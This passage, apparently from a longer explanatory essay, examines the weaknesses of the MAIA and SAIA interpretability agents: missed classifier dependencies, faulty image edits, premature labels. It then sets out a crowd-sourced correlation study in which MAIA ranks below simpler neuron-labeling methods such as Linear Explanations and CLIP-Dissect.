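In the "or" version, the same incomplete conclusion may pass. Every wooden bench scores high wherever it is. Benches made of other materials score low unless they are on a beach, and one exception among ten barely changes the average. Editing images is also less informative. If MAIA or SAIA starts with a wooden bench on a beach and changes the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach, so the material appears not to matter.

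SAIA's developers suggest that the agent stops searching too early, once it has found one attribute, and they propose a tree-structured search that would force it to look for more. That may explain the "or" cases in which an agent found one dependency, but each agent found neither dependency in three of the five "or" cases. The developers report that in these cases the agents had trouble isolating the attributes and sometimes settled on a feature that often appears with them. For the bench detector, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the answer is related to the truth but names neither dependency.

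Image generators can hide a dependency in a similar way. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man. A tie classifier that depends on the wearer being male would then give high scores to nearly every test image, so the scores would not show that gender mattered. When the developers varied how often the generator drew men, SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when most of the people were men.

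Ten classifiers are a small sample, since an agent that found both dependencies a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing on all ten. The task also differs from labeling a neuron. A polysemantic neuron may respond to two unrelated things, such as stairs and fruit, while both of the bench classifier's dependencies are properties of a picture of a bench.

The prompts also differ. MAIA's prompt for neurons says there may be several concepts and asks for all of them. SAIA's prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of the classifier's bias, and both of its sample answers name a single attribute, such as a preference for white dogs. If the MAIA-style agent was given SAIA's prompt, this may have encouraged it to stop at one concept. The original MAIA, with GPT-4V and its own prompt, might therefore score above zero out of ten on polysemantic neurons, but its published forced-choice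 results don't include a separate figure for them.

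## Recorded failures and an outside test

MAIA's experiments are informative only if the images show what it asked for, and Rott Shaham and colleagues found that they sometimes didn't. InstructPix2Pix, the editing model, had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes that depended on where other objects were. Stable Diffusion tended to attach attributes to the wrong part of a picture. Given "a red cup beside a blue book", for example, it might draw a blue cup.

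A failed image edit can mislead MAIA because the unchanged image still produces an activation. Suppose a neuron responds to people, and MAIA tries to replace the person in a picture with a vase. If the editor leaves the person there, the activation stays high, and MAIA may conclude that the neuron also responds to vases. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that such errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer.

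The prompt's ban on "remove" instructions doesn't prevent this error, since the vase instruction already asked for a replacement and still failed. The second instance of GPT-4V, which isn't shown MAIA's hypotheses, might reveal the error by reporting a person where the instruction called for a vase. A better image generator should also help, and switching to DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's scores on two of the three models.

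### The underwater image

Other errors were MAIA's own. In one published example, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than the exemplars had, then stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fit that one image.

This is weak evidence for a label. An underwater picture is also blue, dim and hazy, and the neuron might respond to any of those properties. MAIA could have written one more program to test the neuron on images of a clear blue sky, a foggy street and a brightly lit aquarium. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA "sometimes" stops like this, but they don't report how often.

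They call the underwater example confirmation bias. MIT CSAIL lists two separate problems. MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis, and it sometimes reaches "premature conclusions based on minimal evidence". The second GPT-4V instance addresses only the first problem, because it gives MAIA no signal that one image is too few. SAIA's self-check on 20 new images is closer to what the underwater example needed.

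MAIA's answer format makes the problem worse because it has no place for a confidence level or a list of untested alternatives. A label based on one striking picture looks as firm as one based on ten careful experiments. Someone could read the log to tell them apart, but few would do that for thousands of neurons.

In *Beyond Top Activations*, MAIA ran with GPT-4o and sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity" as its label. This lets MAIA decline to answer but not express partial confidence, so it doesn't help with labels that are probably right but poorly tested.

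### Whether the prompt favors narrow labels

MAIA's prompt may contribute to these errors, but the published experiments did not test this. They varied MAIA's tools and not the wording of its instructions.

The prompt's request for "very specific" descriptions and its rule about updating hypotheses only when activations rise could together keep MAIA from correcting a label that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron returns 10 for underwater scenes and 6 for anything else that is blue. If MAIA tries an underwater scene first and a blue sky later, the 6 for the sky isn't an improvement, so under the rule MAIA would keep its hypotheses, even though the 6 is evidence that "underwater scenes" is too narrow. The log's reminder to keep experimenting might not help either, because the underwater image would presumably have exceeded the reminder's threshold.

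Other parts of the prompt encourage the opposite behavior, including an instruction to run several experiments before answering. MAIA did not follow that instruction in the underwater case, so the prompt's wording can't be the whole explanation.

Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight of AI systems", and that people still need to catch bad images and confirmation bias. They also warn that MAIA's failure to find a behavior isn't evidence that the behavior is absent. For example, a privacy researcher who searched MAIA's labels for "face" would miss a face-detecting neuron that MAIA had labeled "bow ties".

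### Scoring a label on weak responses too

MAIA's own activation test is poorly suited to finding labels that are too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, uses a stricter measure. They presented the final version at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

Their score is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labeled concept across a whole set of images:

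ρ = cov(a, c) / (σₐ σ꜀)

Here a is the neuron's activation on an image, and c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The numerator is the covariance of a and c, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the activation follows the concept perfectly, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relationship.

An invented example shows how this penalizes narrow labels. Imagine a neuron that responds to masks of every kind, but most strongly to Venetian ones, and a set of 100 images:

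| Images | Number | Activation | c for "Venetian masks" | c for "masks" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Venetian masks | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Other masks | 18 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| No masks | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation score** | | | **0.48** | **0.98** |

"Venetian masks" is true of the two top images, but it misses the 18 weaker responses and gets about half the score of "masks".

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that weak responses deserve this much attention. They found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The images that produced lower activations were often very different from the top images and couldn't be reliably predicted from them. If so, a label can fit the top images and still describe little of what the neuron usually contributes to the network.

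### The five methods

The San Diego team first used an automated test to choose five methods, then had crowd workers evaluate their labels. MAIA was one of the five. The others were:

- CLIP-Dissect, the concept-matching method that came close to MAIA on two of the MIT team's models. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, report that it labeled every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.
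- INVERT, which picks the concept whose presence or absence the neuron's activation distinguishes best.
- Describe-and-Dissect, which uses existing AI models to write free-form descriptions, without a fixed list of concepts. It comes from Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*.
- Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × "dog" + 1 × "grass". In this study it could use only one concept per neuron.

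Three of these four come from the group that ran the study, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. However, one of the three, Describe-and-Dissect, did badly.

### How the crowd workers judged labels

The study covered 100 random neurons from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, taken from layer 4 of a ResNet-50 and layer 11 of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Each neuron had five labels, making 1,000 neuron-label pairs.

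Workers saw a label with 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept. Judging all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would have cost about $600 per pair, so the team used 180 images per pair and had three workers judge each one. The whole study cost $2,160.

A random sample of 180 photos might contain no Venetian masks. The team therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images contained the concept. They oversampled images likely to affect the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling.

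The main analysis also uses SigLIP to interpret the workers' answers, which were wrong about 23% of the time in a trial with known answers. It starts from SigLIP's estimate of the probability that a concept is present and updates it with the three votes. Two yes votes and one no vote raise an initial probability of 5% to only about 15%, but raise one of 50% to about 77%.

The team also ran a version that gives every image the same 5% starting probability, so only the human votes distinguish the images. The table shows average correlation scores from both analyses. The last column averages the two networks.

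| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP | Average, with SigLIP | Average, human votes only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

### MAIA's place in the ranking

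MAIA came fourth in the main analysis and last when only the human votes counted. Linear Explanations beat it by a statistically significant margin on both networks and in both analyses.

CLIP-Dissect's lead over MAIA is fairly convincing on ResNet-50, where it is about three times its standard error if the two methods' errors are independent. On ViT-B/16, the lead could be due to chance. The order of the bottom three methods is even less certain. In the study's 2025 version, which used half as many images per label, MAIA was slightly ahead of both INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect.

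Linear Explanations had an advantage because it was the only method designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activations, which is what the correlation score measures. The tested version also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, which may give its labels a further advantage in an analysis that relies on SigLIP. When only the human votes counted, its lead over MAIA remained statistically significant, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect did not.

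MAIA, by contrast, was prompted to identify what *maximally* activates a neuron, and "Venetian masks" would be a defensible answer. A low correlation score therefore doesn't prove that MAIA failed at its assigned task. But people who want to know when a neuron is active at all, perhaps to find every neuron involved in recognizing faces, need a broader description.

The scores were low for every method, partly because many neurons don't fit a single concept. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to both trains and invertebrates. Some ViT-B/16 neurons were much easier to describe, including one that seemed to respond only to mountain goats and Alpine ibex. Labels for several of these neurons scored above 0.5.

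### Why MAIA scored low

The San Diego team gives two reasons why MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect didn't beat simpler methods. Both methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more.

The first reason fits the underwater example and the wording of MAIA's prompt. But it doesn't easily explain why CLIP-Dissect did better than MAIA, since the team says CLIP-Dissect wasn't designed for the whole range of activations either.

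MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one ResNet-50 neuron, but some of its labels for other neurons were too specific or missed the concept entirely. The published standard errors are the same for MAIA and CLIP-Dissect on each network in the main analysis, so MAIA's scores varied across neurons about as much as CLIP-Dissect's. MAIA's scores were lower on average, though, so it may still have produced more labels that were useless.

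A third reason may be the judges, who were crowd workers rather than experts. The team note that they may favor simple labels over complex ones that require specialized knowledge. MAIA writes its labels freely, while INVERT and CLIP-Dissect choose from lists of concepts. The workers also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Labels like "Undetermined Selectivity" lowered agreement, since nobody can sensibly pick out the images that contain it. The test presumably treats such a label as useless, so MAIA gets no credit for reporting that it couldn't determine what a neuron responds to.

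### Comparison with the MIT results

No human experts wrote labels for this study, so it can't show whether MAIA matches them. If experts had received MAIA's prompt, they might also have described only the strongest responses and scored poorly.

The study also used different networks from those in the MIT paper and covered only late layers. Testing only late layers probably didn't disadvantage MAIA, because its labels in the MIT tests were generally more predictive there than in early layers. The San Diego team suggests, though, that the older methods based on labeled image collections might do better in early layers.

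Both groups found that MAIA outperformed MILAN. The San Diego team compared the two in the automated test it used to choose its five methods, which used SigLIP to check whether each concept was present. MAIA scored 0.140 to MILAN's 0.092 on ResNet-50, and 0.150 to 0.019 on ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 gap may exaggerate MAIA's advantage, because MILAN needs a map showing where in the image a neuron responded. The ViT-B/16 neurons each returned only a single number, so the team filled a map with copies of it.

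### Cost, missing labels and open models

Labeling 100 neurons with MAIA cost about $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for ViT-B/16. At that rate, labeling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,300. The San Diego team put MAIA's running time for the layer at about 255 hours, compared with 55 hours for Describe-and-Dissect, one hour for MILAN and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect.

By those figures, MAIA compares poorly with CLIP-Dissect, which also scored higher, but more favorably with human experts. MAIA's labels cost roughly $1 each, while the experts in the MIT study typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron.

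The costs include some repeated runs. On the first attempt, MAIA returned no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the ViT-B/16 neurons, so the team ran it again on those. A single run would have left 10% to 20% of the neurons without labels, although a missing label is easier to notice than a wrong one.

The team also tried to avoid OpenAI's fees by using three open vision-language models, including Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters. None worked well. They failed to write code that would run, lost track of the images in long prompts, and could accept only one image at a time.

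*AnyBottle* does run MAIA on local models. It supplies the exemplars at the start and instructs the agent to prefer small experiments, with one to three image prompts or edits per program. The system prompt still calls for a "specific visual concept", but it instructs the agent to update its hypotheses after seeing results and doesn't require higher activations before an update.

*AnyBottle* also applies MAIA to units from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler components, each ideally tied to one concept. The San Diego team had suggested that methods based on language models might do better on such units, because a unit's strongest responses would be more representative of its other responses.
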